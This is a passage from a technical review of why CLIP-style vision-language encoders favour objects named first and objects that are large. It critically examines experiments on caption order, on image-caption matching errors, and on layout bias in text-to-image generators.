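Suppose the image embedding of a photograph with a dog and a cup gives the larger object a weight of 3 and the smaller one a weight of 1, and that the object named first is the larger one in 70 percent of photographs. Across all photographs with the caption "a dog and a cup", the average weight of the dog is then 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4, and that of the cup is 1.6. All these photographs share one caption embedding. The embedding with the highest average cosine similarity to them points in the direction of their average, so it gives the dog 1.5 times the weight of the cup. For "a cup and a dog", the weights are reversed.

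Both assumptions are necessary. If the image encoder weighted the two objects equally, or if the larger object came first only half the time, both averages would be 2 and word order would make no difference. The real loss also pushes mismatched pairs apart, so a trained encoder may not end up exactly at this average, but the example shows which way training shifts it.

An object's name also carries information about its size. A bus is usually larger than a fork, so the same mechanism could give "bus" more weight wherever it appears in the caption. A model could have this preference for certain words without having one for the first position.

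### The order of objects in training captions

Abbasi and colleagues checked the second link on a random sample of 200,000 image-caption pairs from LAION. They used the language model Llama 3 to extract the objects named in each caption and the detector Grounding DINO to locate them in the image. They then traced the objects' outlines with the Segment Anything Model (SAM) to measure their areas. In most captions, the largest object came early.

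The result was the same for COCO captions that name two, three, four and five objects, each counted separately. The preliminary paper, *Analyzing CLIP’s Performance Limitations in Multi-Object Scenarios*, describes a slightly different procedure for COCO, which used another detector (OWL2) and measured the areas of bounding boxes instead of outlines. A box exaggerates the size of thin diagonal objects such as skis, so it is reassuring that both methods lead to the same conclusion.

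This is good evidence that size and order go together in captions, but size may not be the reason for the order. People tend to photograph their subject large and name it first, so the text encoder could have learned that the first object is the subject, rather than that it is the largest. Comparing captions of photographs with a small subject, such as a bird in front of a building, would help separate these explanations.

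### Captions that open with a large object

The third link is the hardest to test. Abbasi and colleagues sorted the object names of DomainNet by physical size into small (smaller than a school bag), medium (between a school bag and a medium-sized car), and large (anything larger). They then wrote captions that listed four objects, a large or small one followed by three medium ones. In the text-based retrieval test, the first object was the nearest match more often when it was large. They take this as a sign that the image encoder's size preference has reached the text embeddings.

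The sorting contains mistakes, such as a rhinoceros in the small list. But that list has 135 entries, so one misplaced animal hardly affects the average, and such mistakes would more likely hide a real difference than create one.

A more serious problem is that the two lists also differ in name length. Ten of the 43 large objects have multi-word names, such as "aircraft carrier", "hot air balloon" and "The Eiffel Tower", while every name on the small list is a single word. A name with more tokens could influence the embedding more for that reason alone. Physical size is also a poor stand-in for size in pictures, since the sun and the moon are on the large list but usually take up little of a photograph.

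Even if this result were clean, it would show only that the names of large objects carry more weight. The large objects always came first in these captions, so the test can't show whether their names would have the same advantage in last place. If they did, the effect would come from the words themselves rather than their position, and it would do little to explain why "cup" gains weight when it moves to the front of a ComCO caption.

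### Changes during training and differences between models

Abbasi and colleagues also ran the text-based retrieval test on checkpoints of a model trained on LAION, saved after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 billion training samples. With lists of three to eight objects, the first object's share rose during training. They suggest that the preference accumulates as it passes from the image encoder to the text encoder.

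The trend ties the preference to training, but many things an encoder learns become stronger with more training. The same trend would also appear if the text encoder had learned the preference from captions, without any influence from object size. Abbasi and colleagues tracked only the text encoder. Running the image-based test on the same checkpoints would show whether the size preference comes first, as the hypothesis requires.

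Comparing trained models gives another rough check. If one preference contributes to the other, models with a strong size preference should also have a strong first-mention preference. The appendix's results for four-object ComCO scenes and captions roughly fit this prediction, with a rank correlation of 0.71 between the two preferences across eight models (1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation).

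On COCO, the relation reverses. Of the six models tested there, OpenAI's model and NegCLIP have the strongest size preferences and the weakest first-mention preferences. The rank correlation between the two preferences is about −0.5 with pictures as targets and −0.7 with object names. Six or eight models are too few to settle the matter, especially since several share training data or are derived from one another. Still, the hypothesis fails this check on COCO, where it should have held best because photographs are closer to the encoders' training data than renders are.

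### Encoders with other attention or without images

Abbasi and colleagues reject causal attention as the explanation for the preference. With causal attention, information about the first object's name can reach the end marker through every later word, which might explain the preference without reference to images. But the XLM-RoBERTa variant has bidirectional attention and still matches the first of four objects in 44.03 percent of retrievals.

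That result shows that the preference doesn't require causal attention, though causal attention may still contribute to it. The variant has the weakest first-mention preference of the eight models on four-object ComCO captions, and the preliminary paper's figure of 34 percent would make it weaker still. With five objects, its shares for the first and second objects are almost equal, at 28.9 and 26.9 percent. The variant also differs from the others in its vocabulary and pretraining, so the comparison can't measure how much causal attention contributes.

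The second control uses Sentence-BERT (SBERT) and SimCSE, two language models trained without images to give sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings. The table shows, in percent, their results on the text-based retrieval test with four ComCO objects, beside those of a CLIP model that Abbasi and colleagues don't identify further.

| Object matched | CLIP | SBERT | SimCSE |
|---|---|---|---|
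| First | 56.28 | 29.02 | 27.59 |
| Second | 22.71 | 19.80 | 19.07 |
| Third | 13.17 | 17.50 | 17.76 |
| Fourth | 7.48 | 33.57 | 34.83 |

SBERT and SimCSE, which are trained only on text, match the last-mentioned object most often. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that CLIP's training on images and text contributes to its preference for the first. SimCSE, like CLIP, learns from a contrastive loss, so a contrastive loss is evidently not enough to produce this preference.

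The three encoders differ in other ways, though. SBERT and SimCSE start from language models with bidirectional attention, learn from sentences instead of web captions, and don't pool at an end marker. Any of these differences could have shifted the preference. SBERT and SimCSE also match the first object more often than either middle one, so an encoder can mildly favor the first object without being trained on images.

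Other text-only encoders favour the beginning of a text much as CLIP does. Wu and Albreiki (2025) review several such findings in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*. In one, Coelho and colleagues found that web search encoders had no preference for the beginning after pretraining as language models, but developed one after contrastive training on text. They attribute it to writers putting the most important information first. In another, Goel and colleagues found that eight text embedding models all overweight the start of a text, which they attribute to cutting off long texts during training.

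These findings suggest a simpler explanation than the transfer hypothesis. Contrastive training rewards a text encoder for giving more weight to the start of a text whenever the start gives the most information about what the text has to match. CLIP matches text to images, and the image encoder's size preference may strengthen the effect, but a text encoder could learn to favour the start without that preference.

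### A theorem about incomplete embeddings

Abbasi and colleagues add a theoretical argument that CLIP can reach a low loss with a text encoder that leaves out some of the caption's content. They represent this content as a vector $z$ with $d$ independent entries, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A second vector $w$ holds what the image shows but the caption omits. The image depends on both vectors, and the caption depends only on $z$.

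Ideally, both encoders would recover $z$ exactly. The theorem compares such a pair with a pair that both drop the same $k$ entries of $z$ and keep the rest. Under the theorem, if $k$ stays fixed while $d$ grows without limit, the two pairs reach the same loss.

The proof looks at matching and mismatched pairs separately. For a matching pair, both encoders output the same vector, so the cosine similarity is 1 whether or not they drop any entries. For a mismatched pair with contents $z$ and $z'$, it is

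$$\frac{z\cdot z'}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert z'\rVert}=\frac{\frac1d\sum_i z_i z'_i}{\frac{\lVert z\rVert}{\sqrt d}\cdot\frac{\lVert z'\rVert}{\sqrt d}}$$

As $d$ grows, the law of large numbers takes the numerator to 0 and both factors of the denominator to 1, so the similarity goes to 0. Dropping $k$ entries leaves $d-k$, which also grows without limit, so the same argument applies. With $b$ wrong captions in the batch, the probability of choosing the right one therefore approaches

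$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+b\,e^{0}}=\frac{e}{e+b}$$

for complete and incomplete encoders alike. (Abbasi and colleagues call this expression the loss. The actual loss is its negative logarithm, but the conclusion is the same.)

The formula has no temperature, which is equivalent to setting the factor $t$ in CLIP's loss to 1. In a batch of 32,768 pairs, even perfect encoders would then have a loss of 9.4, barely better than the 10.4 for guessing. Abbasi and colleagues call the loss of the incomplete encoders excellent, which isn't true at this temperature. With $t$ included, the limit becomes $e^t/(e^t+b)$, and the loss is about 0.02 at CLIP's starting value of $t$ (about 14) and practically zero at the ceiling of 100. Complete and incomplete encoders still have the same loss, so CLIP's learned temperature makes the theorem more relevant to practice.

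The theorem depends on the captions in a batch being independent of each other. Suppose the batch also contains a hard negative that differs from the correct caption only in one entry, which the incomplete encoders drop. These encoders score both captions equally, so their loss for choosing between the two is 0.69. For complete encoders with 512 entries, reversing the sign of a typical entry lowers the similarity from 1 to about 0.996. This difference barely reduces their loss at $t=1$, but reduces it to 0.52 at $t=100$. A high $t$ can therefore reward an encoder for keeping small details, provided that the batch contains captions that differ only in those details.

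The theorem doesn't explain why CLIP retains the first-mentioned object. It treats all entries of $z$ as equivalent, so it gives no reason to drop any particular $k$ of them. It also describes encoders that lose the same kind of content from every caption, for example by never representing forks, whereas CLIP's text encoder gives a fork a lot of weight when the caption names it first and little when it comes last. Word order isn't visible in the image, so it can't be part of the content that the two encoders share unless it correlates with something visible, such as size. The theorem allows CLIP to lose information, but explaining which information it loses requires the transfer hypothesis or something like it.

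Abbasi and colleagues expect a model with more complete text embeddings to have a weaker preference for the first-mentioned object. To check this, they tested a model trained on hard negatives, which their tables label SugarCrepe, after the benchmark. It matches the first of four objects in 44.29 percent of retrievals, less often than most of the other models. NegCLIP is a better comparison because its starting model, OpenAI's ViT-B/32, is known. Contrary to the prediction, NegCLIP matches the first object slightly more often than that model (51.6 percent compared with 50.3).

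### Missing information in captions

The theorem also assumes that the image encoder can output exactly what the caption describes, but it can't, because it never sees the caption. A photograph of a kitchen might be captioned "a dog" or "my new table", and the image embedding has to be the same for both. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, call this mismatch an information imbalance and argue that it explains why CLIP favours some content over the rest. The best the image encoder can do is give most weight to whatever a caption is most likely to mention.

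They studied the preference for objects over attributes such as colour. For each encoder, they measured how much more similar two images are when they share an object than when they don't, then subtracted the same difference for attributes:

$$\tfrac12\left(\bar s^{+}_{\text{obj}}-\bar s^{-}_{\text{obj}}\right)-\tfrac12\left(\bar s^{+}_{\text{att}}-\bar s^{-}_{\text{att}}\right)$$

Here $\bar s^{+}$ is the average similarity of images that share the object or attribute, and $\bar s^{-}$ is the average for those that don't. Most of the 98 models in the study have a positive value, which means a preference for objects.

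Schrodi and colleagues propose that the preference for objects over attributes depends on how likely a caption is to mention something when the image shows it. Word frequency can't explain the preference, since captions in LAION-2B contain more attribute words than object words. To test their proposal, they trained small CLIP models on pictures of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and other ways. In each of five training sets, one factor appeared in every caption and the others in only some. Each model favoured the factor that its captions always mentioned. When captions mentioned more attributes, the preference for the digit itself shrank.

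The captions in these experiments list their words in random order, so a preference for certain content can develop without any cue from word order. This supports a broader version of the first link in the transfer hypothesis, in which the image encoder gives more weight to whatever captions usually mention. Large objects would then get more weight both because people mention them more often and because they cover more patches.

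This argument explains less about the text encoder. Schrodi and colleagues point out that nearly everything in a caption is also in its image, so training puts little pressure on the text encoder to leave anything out. Accordingly, their models show weaker preferences on the text side. A first-mention preference would develop only if something in training led the text encoder to discount the later objects. An image embedding that barely contains those objects could have this effect.

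They also trained CLIP on real captions from CC12M, a set of 12 million web images. In some versions, they deleted half or three quarters of each caption. Models trained on fuller captions were better at retrieval, and their image and text embeddings were closer together. This shows that missing information matters with real captions too, but the experiment didn't measure preferences for particular objects or positions.

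### Salient objects in synthetic training data

A follow-up from the same group at the University of Freiburg comes closer to manipulating caption order. Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, wanted to know why CLIP fails to link attributes to the right objects. They placed one or two handwritten digits in a 3 × 3 grid and varied six attributes, including colour and rotation. They then trained small CLIP models from scratch while controlling four properties of the data:

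- how often an image contains two digits
- how often the caption mentions both
- how many attributes the caption gives per digit
- how often one digit is salient, which means that it sits in the centre and the caption always names it first.

To find realistic values, 100 image-caption pairs from CC12M were annotated by hand. About 95 percent of the images showed several objects, the captions mentioned around 60 percent of the objects, and most objects had no attribute. At least one object stood out in about 90 percent of the images.

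In the test, a model chooses between the correct caption and one with an attribute swapped between the two digits, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table gives accuracy in percent for colour and averaged over all six attributes. The ideal data always has two digits in both image and caption, an average of 3.5 attributes per digit and no salient digits.

| Training data | Colour | Average |
|---|---|---|
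| Ideal | 94.7 | 82.8 |
| Ideal, but with realistic saliency | 55.7 | 57.4 |
| Ideal, but with realistically few attributes | 51.4 | 55.2 |
| Ideal, but with some single-digit images | 83.5 | 81.6 |
| Ideal, but with incomplete captions | 95.9 | 83.9 |
| Realistic in all four respects | 50.5 | 51.9 |

Realistic saliency alone removes most of a model's ability to link attributes to objects. Gurung and colleagues single it out as a likely key factor, although in the same table a realistic shortage of attributes reduces that ability slightly more. Too many attributes also reduce it, because a long enough list identifies the picture even if the model doesn't learn which attribute belongs to which digit. Incomplete captions alone do no harm here.

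Larger batches and embeddings don't make up for the shortcomings of realistic data. With both at their largest, the average is 59 percent for realistic data and 99 percent for ideal data. Training on swapped captions, as in NegCLIP, helps more, but using the smaller batch and embedding, it still reaches only about 67 percent with realistic data.

Gurung and colleagues suggest that the model can use salient objects as a shortcut, matching most images to their captions by representing mainly the salient object, without linking attributes to objects. They add in a footnote that the text encoder can identify the salient object because the caption always names it first. The transfer hypothesis depends on this link, because an encoder that learns to rely on the salient object would then rely on the first-mentioned object in text.

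The study doesn't show that this happens, since it measures links between attributes and objects, not how much weight each object has. Its definition of saliency combines central placement, a guaranteed mention and first place in the caption, so any of the three could be responsible. Size isn't one of them, so the result is more relevant to the idea that the text encoder learns to follow the subject of the picture. Digits with six attributes are much simpler than web images, though Gurung and colleagues found the same trends when they tested combinations of digits and attributes that hadn't occurred in training.

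### Late positions with little training

Most web captions are short, so the text encoder gets little training on the later positions in its 77-token window. Wu and Albreiki cite an estimate that fewer than 20 positions are well trained. Words in the remaining positions might have less influence because the model never learned to use their position embeddings properly.

Poor training of late positions can't explain the results for plain lists. "Dog and cup and fork and book" has only seven words, so even its last object falls within the first 20 positions. The longer template, which gives each object an adjective and adds a closing phrase, extends past position 20. If poorly trained positions caused the preference, it should be stronger in this template, but the first object's lead is generally smaller than in plain lists. Poor training of late positions is a more plausible factor for captions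 of several sentences.

The way a model encodes position seems to matter. Wu and Albreiki kept one segment of each long caption and replaced the rest with padding. They then moved the segment to different positions and measured how often the model still ranked the right image first. Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP with a 248-token window and further training on long captions, did best when the segment was at the start, whichever part of the caption it came from. Moving the opening segment from the first of six positions to the third lowered Long-CLIP's accuracy from 58.2 to 48.5 percent.

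The same move lowered accuracy from 66 to 6.5 percent for TULIP, which encodes relative rather than absolute word positions. TULIP is also a larger model with different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position encoding. Captions that begin with padding are also unlike anything in training, but the preference for the start remained when Wu and Albreiki replaced the padding with meaningless filler text.

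They ran a similar test on short captions with OpenAI's ViT-B/16, which also favoured early positions, though less strongly. In this test they moved four-token segments across the whole 77-token window, so undertrained positions may account for part of the effect.

### Training on shuffled captions

The evidence for the transfer hypothesis is mostly correlational. Training CLIP from scratch three times on the same images could test it directly. The first model would get the original captions, the second would get the same captions with their objects in random order, and the third would get a version that always names the smallest object first. If the hypothesis is right, the second model should have no first-mention preference, and the third should prefer the last-mentioned object. If causal attention or position encoding is responsible, all three models should favour the first-mentioned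 object.

No one appears to have published this experiment. Wu and Albreiki came closest with Shuffled Long-CLIP, which they trained like Long-CLIP but with each caption's sentences in random order. A long caption usually opens with a summary of the image, and shuffling removes the link between that summary and the first position.

Shuffling weakened the preference for the start but didn't eliminate it. When Wu and Albreiki moved the opening segment to the end, accuracy fell from 58.1 to 27.8 percent for ordinary Long-CLIP and from 58.1 to 38.2 percent for the shuffled version, so shuffling removed about a third of the drop. They conclude that the position of important information in training captions partly explains the preference.

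The remaining two thirds could come from the training data rather than the architecture. Both versions started from a CLIP model that had already learned from hundreds of millions of captions in their natural order, and the further training may have been too short to undo that. Lavoie and colleagues also suspect that pretraining is why some sensitivity to position remained after their own retraining. Shuffling sentences also doesn't change the order within each sentence, so the dog still comes first in "a dog next to a cup".

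Training from scratch would avoid both problems, and the Freiburg digit scenes are simple enough that it would take little compute. The experiment would require training Gurung and colleagues' models on a version of the data in which the salient digit comes first in only half the captions. The text-based retrieval test could then show whether the preference for the first digit goes away.

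## What happens to image-caption matching when size and order vary together

The object retrieval tests examine one encoder at a time, but a matching score depends on both encoders. To see how the two preferences combine, Abbasi and colleagues gave several models an image with a correct caption and a wrong one that named one object not in the image. They recorded how often the correct caption scored higher. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

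The test has two versions. In the favourable version, the right caption starts with the largest object and the wrong caption starts with the object missing from the image. In the unfavourable version, those objects come last in their captions. The captions below are for an image of a large toaster, a car and a hat.

| Caption | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "a toaster and a car and a hat" | "a car and a hat and a toaster" |
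| Wrong | "a truck and a car and a hat" | "a toaster and a car and a truck" |

The next table shows the percentage of cases in which each model chose the right caption. The last row is for the model trained on hard negatives that Abbasi and colleagues label SugarCrepe.

| Model | ComCO, favourable | ComCO, unfavourable | COCO, favourable | COCO, unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP DataComp | 99.99 | 67.50 | 71.2 | 54.2 |
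| CLIP Roberta | 99.98 | 64.75 | 72.2 | 54.1 |
| SigLIP | 99.49 | 72.36 | 64.8 | 39.5 |
| OpenAI CLIP | 99.59 | 52.23 | 63.5 | 26.4 |
| NegCLIP | 96.82 | 46.94 | 72.0 | 28.7 |
| SugarCrepe | 98.55 | 60.43 | 80.0 | 40.9 |

On ComCO, OpenAI's CLIP drops from 99.59 to 52.23 percent, about what guessing would give. SigLIP holds up best but still drops from 99.49 to 72.36 percent. On COCO photographs, OpenAI's CLIP drops from 63.5 to 26.4 percent and SigLIP from 64.8 to 39.5 percent. OpenAI's CLIP is far below guessing on these photographs, so it systematically gives the wrong caption the higher score.

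### Separating the two changes

Both captions change between the versions, so these drops are not the effect of reordering one caption. In the favourable version, the wrong caption leaves out the toaster, the object that dominates the image embedding. In the unfavourable version, the wrong caption opens with the toaster and leaves out only the hat, so it would be harder to reject even if the right caption stayed the same.

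The preliminary paper, *Analyzing CLIP's Performance Limitations in Multi-Object Scenarios*, has a cleaner design because it keeps the wrong caption in the form "a toaster and a car and a truck" and reorders only the right one, from "a toaster and a car and a hat" to "a car and a hat and a toaster". With four ComCO objects, this reordering lowers the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 from 80.48 to 60.71 percent.

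The two papers can be combined because the reordered captions in the preliminary paper follow the same pattern as those in the unfavourable version. The results for two models agree to the second decimal, at 52.23 percent for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and 46.94 percent for NegCLIP, so the "OpenAI CLIP" in the table above is probably the ViT-B/32. Its accuracy is 99.59 percent in the favourable version, 73.22 percent when the wrong caption changes, and 52.23 percent when the right caption changes too. About 26 of the 47 percentage points lost therefore come from the harder wrong caption and 21 from reordering the right one. For NegCLIP, the split is 20 and 30 points. The split might differ if the right caption changed first, but neither paper tests that combination.

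The preliminary paper also varies the number of objects. Each cell in this table gives the accuracy on ComCO when the correct caption mentions the largest object first, then the accuracy when it mentions that object last.

| Model | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects | 5 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 92.21 / 88.96 | 89.85 / 84.39 | 84.73 / 74.09 | 84.31 / 69.09 |
| ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 87.32 / 83.56 | 83.96 / 74.93 | 80.48 / 60.71 | 78.12 / 50.94 |
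| ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 79.79 / 74.36 | 77.20 / 66.71 | 73.22 / 52.23 | 72.13 / 44.35 |
| ViT-L/14 (LAION) | 89.96 / 83.62 | 87.02 / 72.23 | 82.82 / 50.62 | 82.33 / 40.76 |
| NegCLIP | 81.32 / 72.62 | 79.30 / 62.65 | 76.68 / 46.94 | 75.33 / 37.50 |

Reordering lowers accuracy by only 3 to 9 points when there are two objects, but by 15 to 42 points when there are five. With five objects, three of the models score below chance.

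If the first-mention preference causes these losses, models with a stronger preference should lose more. The two ViT-L/14 models fit this prediction. With four ComCO objects, the LAION model has the stronger preference and loses 32 points, while OpenAI's loses 20. With four SimCO shapes, their preferences are nearly equal and so are their losses (12 and 11 points). Across all eight models in the preliminary paper, however, the rank correlation between preference and loss is only 0.5, mainly because SigLIP has a fairly strong preference and the smallest loss. The preference also fails to predict losses across datasets. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 has a stronger preference on SimCO than on ComCO but loses only about half as much.

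### How the two preferences reverse a choice

A toy example shows how a correct caption can score lower than an incorrect one. Suppose an image embedding contains objects a, b and c with weights 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, and the three positions in a caption have weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An object x that isn't in the image has weight zero. A caption's score is the sum, over the objects it names, of image weight times position weight. For "a, b, c", this gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64.

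| Captions | Right caption's score | Wrong caption's score | Margin | Accuracy of ViT-B/32 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a, b, c" against "x, b, c" | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 99.59 |
| "a, b, c" against "a, b, x" | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 73.22 |
| "b, c, a" against "a, b, x" | 0.44 | 0.60 | −0.16 | 52.23 |

Moving the large object to the end of the caption lowers the correct caption's score from 0.64 to 0.44, so it scores below a caption that names an object missing from the image. Dividing by the lengths of the embeddings wouldn't change this, because all the caption vectors have the same length. The invented weights exaggerate the problem a little, since a negative margin should mean an accuracy below 50 percent.

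The reversal requires both preferences. If the image encoder weighted all three objects equally, or the text encoder weighted all caption positions equally, the right caption would score the same in every order and always higher than "a, b, x".

More generally, let $L$ be the image weight of the large object, $s$ that of each small one, and $p_1$ and $p_n$ the weights of the first and last positions. The reordered right caption beats the wrong one by

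$$s\,p_1-L\,(p_1-p_n)$$

so it loses whenever

$$\frac{L}{s}>\frac{p_1}{p_1-p_n}$$

With position weights of 0.6 and 0.1, the threshold is 1.2, so the large object needs just over 1.2 times the weight of a small one to cause an error. In a two-object caption with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the threshold is 3. If the last position loses weight relative to the first as a list grows, the threshold falls toward 1, which would explain why reordering lowers accuracy more when there are more objects. Accuracy also declines in longer lists when the large object stays in front, where the margin is $s\,p_n$ and shrinks with the weight of the last position.

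The example assumes that the score is a sum over words and that naming an absent object doesn't lower it. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025), a study of how individual words and image regions contribute to CLIP's score, supports both assumptions as a first approximation. Adding a matching word to a base word such as "horse" usually raised the score, while adding a mismatched word left it nearly unchanged.

*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) qualifies the second assumption. It estimates how much each pairing of a caption part and an image region adds to the score. Pairing an object's name with that object's own region gave a positive value in 97.1 percent of cases, but pairing it with a different object's region gave a negative value in 65.6 percent. Naming an absent object may therefore lower the score. In the toy example, though, x is in the last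 position, where its image weight would have to be below −1.6, twice the size of the large object's positive weight, for the correct caption to score higher.

### Unusual sentences in the COCO test

The COCO results are harder to interpret because the captions are full sentences, which Abbasi and colleagues rewrote with the language model GPT-4o. In their example, a photograph shows a dog at a car window. The correct caption in the unfavourable condition is "Looking out the side of a car door window is an adorable dog". The incorrect caption has the usual word order, with "window" replaced by "mirror".

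An encoder might score the right caption lower because people rarely write such sentences, much as plausibility affected the ARO results. The wrong caption also describes most of the picture correctly, and a car door often has a mirror. Inverting both captions would show how much of the drop comes from the unusual grammar.

Even in the favourable COCO version, OpenAI's CLIP chooses correctly only 63.5 percent of the time when the wrong caption replaces the main object. It was right for 89 percent of large objects in VL-CheckList, which also swapped a single noun. Something besides object order must make the COCO captions difficult, perhaps the rewriting or similar substitutes such as "cat" for "dog". The ComCO results are better evidence about size and order because their captions are all equally plain lists.

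### Embedding each object separately

If position in the caption causes the errors, removing it should fix many of them. Abbasi and colleagues split each ComCO caption at the word "and", embedded each object's name separately and aggregated the embeddings. On the unfavourable captions, this raised OpenAI CLIP's accuracy from 52.23 to 88.56 percent and NegCLIP's from 46.94 to 96.82 percent. The DataComp, Roberta and SigLIP models reached 97 to 99 percent. NegCLIP also scored exactly 96.82 percent in the favourable version, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

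They don't specify how they aggregated the embeddings, but a plain average shows why the method works. An average is the same in any order, so moving the toaster to the end has no effect. The objects that both captions mention also cancel out. With $g_1,\dots,g_{n-1}$ as the embeddings of the shared objects, the difference between the two scores, before dividing by the lengths of the averages, is

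$$f(I)\cdot\frac{g_1+\dots+g_{n-1}+g_{\text{hat}}}{n}-f(I)\cdot\frac{g_1+\dots+g_{n-1}+g_{\text{truck}}}{n}=\frac{f(I)\cdot(g_{\text{hat}}-g_{\text{truck}})}{n}$$

The test then depends on whether the image matches "a hat" better than "a truck". OpenAI's model gets this right about 89 percent of the time, so the image embedding usually contains enough information to distinguish a small object from an absent one. This is also higher than the 73 percent that the ViT-B/32 reaches on whole captions that mention the largest object first. The hat comes last in those captions and gets little weight, whereas averaging weights all objects equally. In the toy example, averaging increases the margin from 0.04 to 0.13.

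Splitting works on ComCO because "and" only joins the items of a list. In ordinary captions, the order of the objects and the words between them affect the meaning. "A dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" would both be split into "dog" and "cat", so they would have the same average. Splitting at "and" would also turn "a black and white cat" into "a black" and "white cat". Splitting might reduce accuracy only slightly, because CLIP's matching score makes little use of relations, but the average would leave out relations even with a better text encoder.

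Splitting a caption into phrases and averaging their embeddings corrects the weights of the objects, but it may not link attributes to them. Splitting "an orange square and a blue triangle" keeps each colour with its shape within a phrase. But if a phrase's embedding is roughly the sum of its words, as *Grad-ECLIP* suggests, the average is almost the same as for "a blue square and an orange triangle".

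Abbasi and colleagues call their method a heuristic specific to ComCO and suggest that a language model could split more complex captions. An earlier method, *ComCLIP* (2022), retains more of the sentence by dividing it into subjects, predicates and objects. One part can still dominate the decision, as the food cart does in one of its examples, where the caption also mentions several people and a city street.

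### Objects that go missing in generated pictures

Some image generators process prompts with CLIP's text encoder, so the order of objects in a prompt might affect which ones appear in the picture. Abbasi and colleagues wrote 1,000 prompts with four COCO objects each and ran them through three versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022 and 2023. They then used the object detector YOLOv8 to check which objects were present. The table gives the percentage of pictures that contain each object.

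| Generator | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 57.7 | 44.7 | 38.1 | 35.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 62.5 | 49.7 | 47.5 | 42.2 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 79.2 | 69.3 | 59.4 | 64.0 |

Objects named earlier appear more often in all three versions, except that Stable Diffusion XL draws the last object more often than the third. The preliminary paper used LLaVA, a multimodal language model, to judge the pictures and found far fewer of the objects. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the rates were 17.8, 14.6, 13.4 and 12.0 percent for the first through fourth objects. The two judging methods give very different rates, but the first object appears most often in both sets of results.

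The link to CLIP's first-mention preference is indirect. The retrieval tests measure the single vector that CLIP takes from the end marker, whereas Stable Diffusion uses the vectors of all the prompt's tokens. Those vectors also contain information about order. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) compared 230,000 token vectors from COCO captions with the average vector for the same token at each position. For most tokens, the closest average was the one for the token's actual position. A generator could therefore learn its own preference for early tokens, even if CLIP's end-marker vector weighted all objects equally.

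### Layout in newer generators

Newer image generators often replace or supplement CLIP with a text encoder from a language model, but word order still affects their pictures. In *Order Is Not Layout*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026; not the DetailCLIP group) tested nine generators, including FLUX-dev, which combines CLIP with the language model T5, and Qwen-Image, which uses a multimodal language model instead of CLIP. They studied where objects appear in the picture, while Abbasi and colleagues had studied whether the objects appear at all.

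With prompts such as "a cat is standing and a dog is standing", either animal could be on the left. If $N_L$ pictures put the first-mentioned one on the left and $N_R$ put it on the right, the imbalance is

$$100\cdot\left|\frac{N_L-N_R}{N_L+N_R}\right|$$

A value of 0 means an even split and 100 means the same layout every time. Stable Diffusion XL, which uses only CLIP text encoders, has the lowest value, 52.6, and Qwen-Image has the highest, 91.6. Qwen-Image therefore uses the same layout in about 96 percent of the valid pictures.

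This tendency causes errors when objects have a fixed layout in the real world. On a clock face, for example, the 9 belongs on the left and the 3 on the right. Zhang and colleagues wrote 400 prompts about such layouts, naming the objects in both orders. The table shows the percentage of correct layouts for five of the generators.

| Generator | Left object named first | Right object named first |
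|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 83.3 | 23.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 84.8 | 21.1 |
| FLUX-dev | 79.8 | 24.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.8 | 28.2 |
| GPT-Image | 79.5 | 15.3 |

Reversing the order lowers accuracy by 54 to 80 points across all nine generators. Replacing CLIP with a language model evidently doesn't remove the effect, but the drop shrinks to 4 to 15 points when the generators edit an existing image of two subjects.

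Training data is a likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues examined web images that clearly show two entities side by side, with captions that name both. The entity named first was on the left in 89.2 percent of 23,020 pairs from LAION and 87.2 percent of 10,150 pairs from DataComp. Both collections are also used to train contrastive encoders, so this pattern matters for CLIP too. The order in which a caption names entities gives information about their left-right position as well as their size, so there is more than one reason for a text encoder to retain it.

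Zhang and colleagues tried to weaken the habit by fine-tuning two generators on 2,000 caption-image pairs, which included mirrored copies of pictures with their captions unchanged. The imbalance fell from 88.8 to 47.4 for FLUX-dev and from 91.6 to 50.8 for Qwen-Image. When the prompt named the right-hand object first, accuracy rose from 24.7 to 49.3 percent for FLUX-dev and from 28.2 to 57.7 percent for Qwen-Image. These results are consistent with the habit coming from the training data but don't prove it, since fine-tuning could also correct a habit with another cause.

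A second remedy needs no training. These generators start from noise and refine it step by step, and FLUX-dev largely sets the layout at the start. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the order of the two names at the first step, about a quarter of the pictures matched the new order, compared with only about 2 percent when they reversed it at the fifth. They therefore began with a neutral prompt, such as "two people in a park", and switched to "a man and a woman in a park" at the second step. The imbalance fell from 89.9 to 21.8 for one order of the names and from 85.0 to 15.7 for the other.

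*CCG Diffusion* (2026) instead makes the layout explicit. It uses a grammar parser to extract the noun phrases from "a blue banana and a green vase", then adds one sentence placing the banana on the left and another placing the vase on the right. Unlike split-caption averaging, it keeps the original prompt after these sentences, so words outside the noun phrases aren't lost. But it always places the first phrase on the left, so it would put the 3 on the wrong side of the clock if the prompt named it before the 9.

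None of these layout results show whether objects named late in a prompt are still left out of the image, because Zhang and colleagues excluded pictures with a missing entity and used prompts that name only two entities. Running the four-object prompts on FLUX-dev or Qwen-Image would test this.

### Embedding models built on language models

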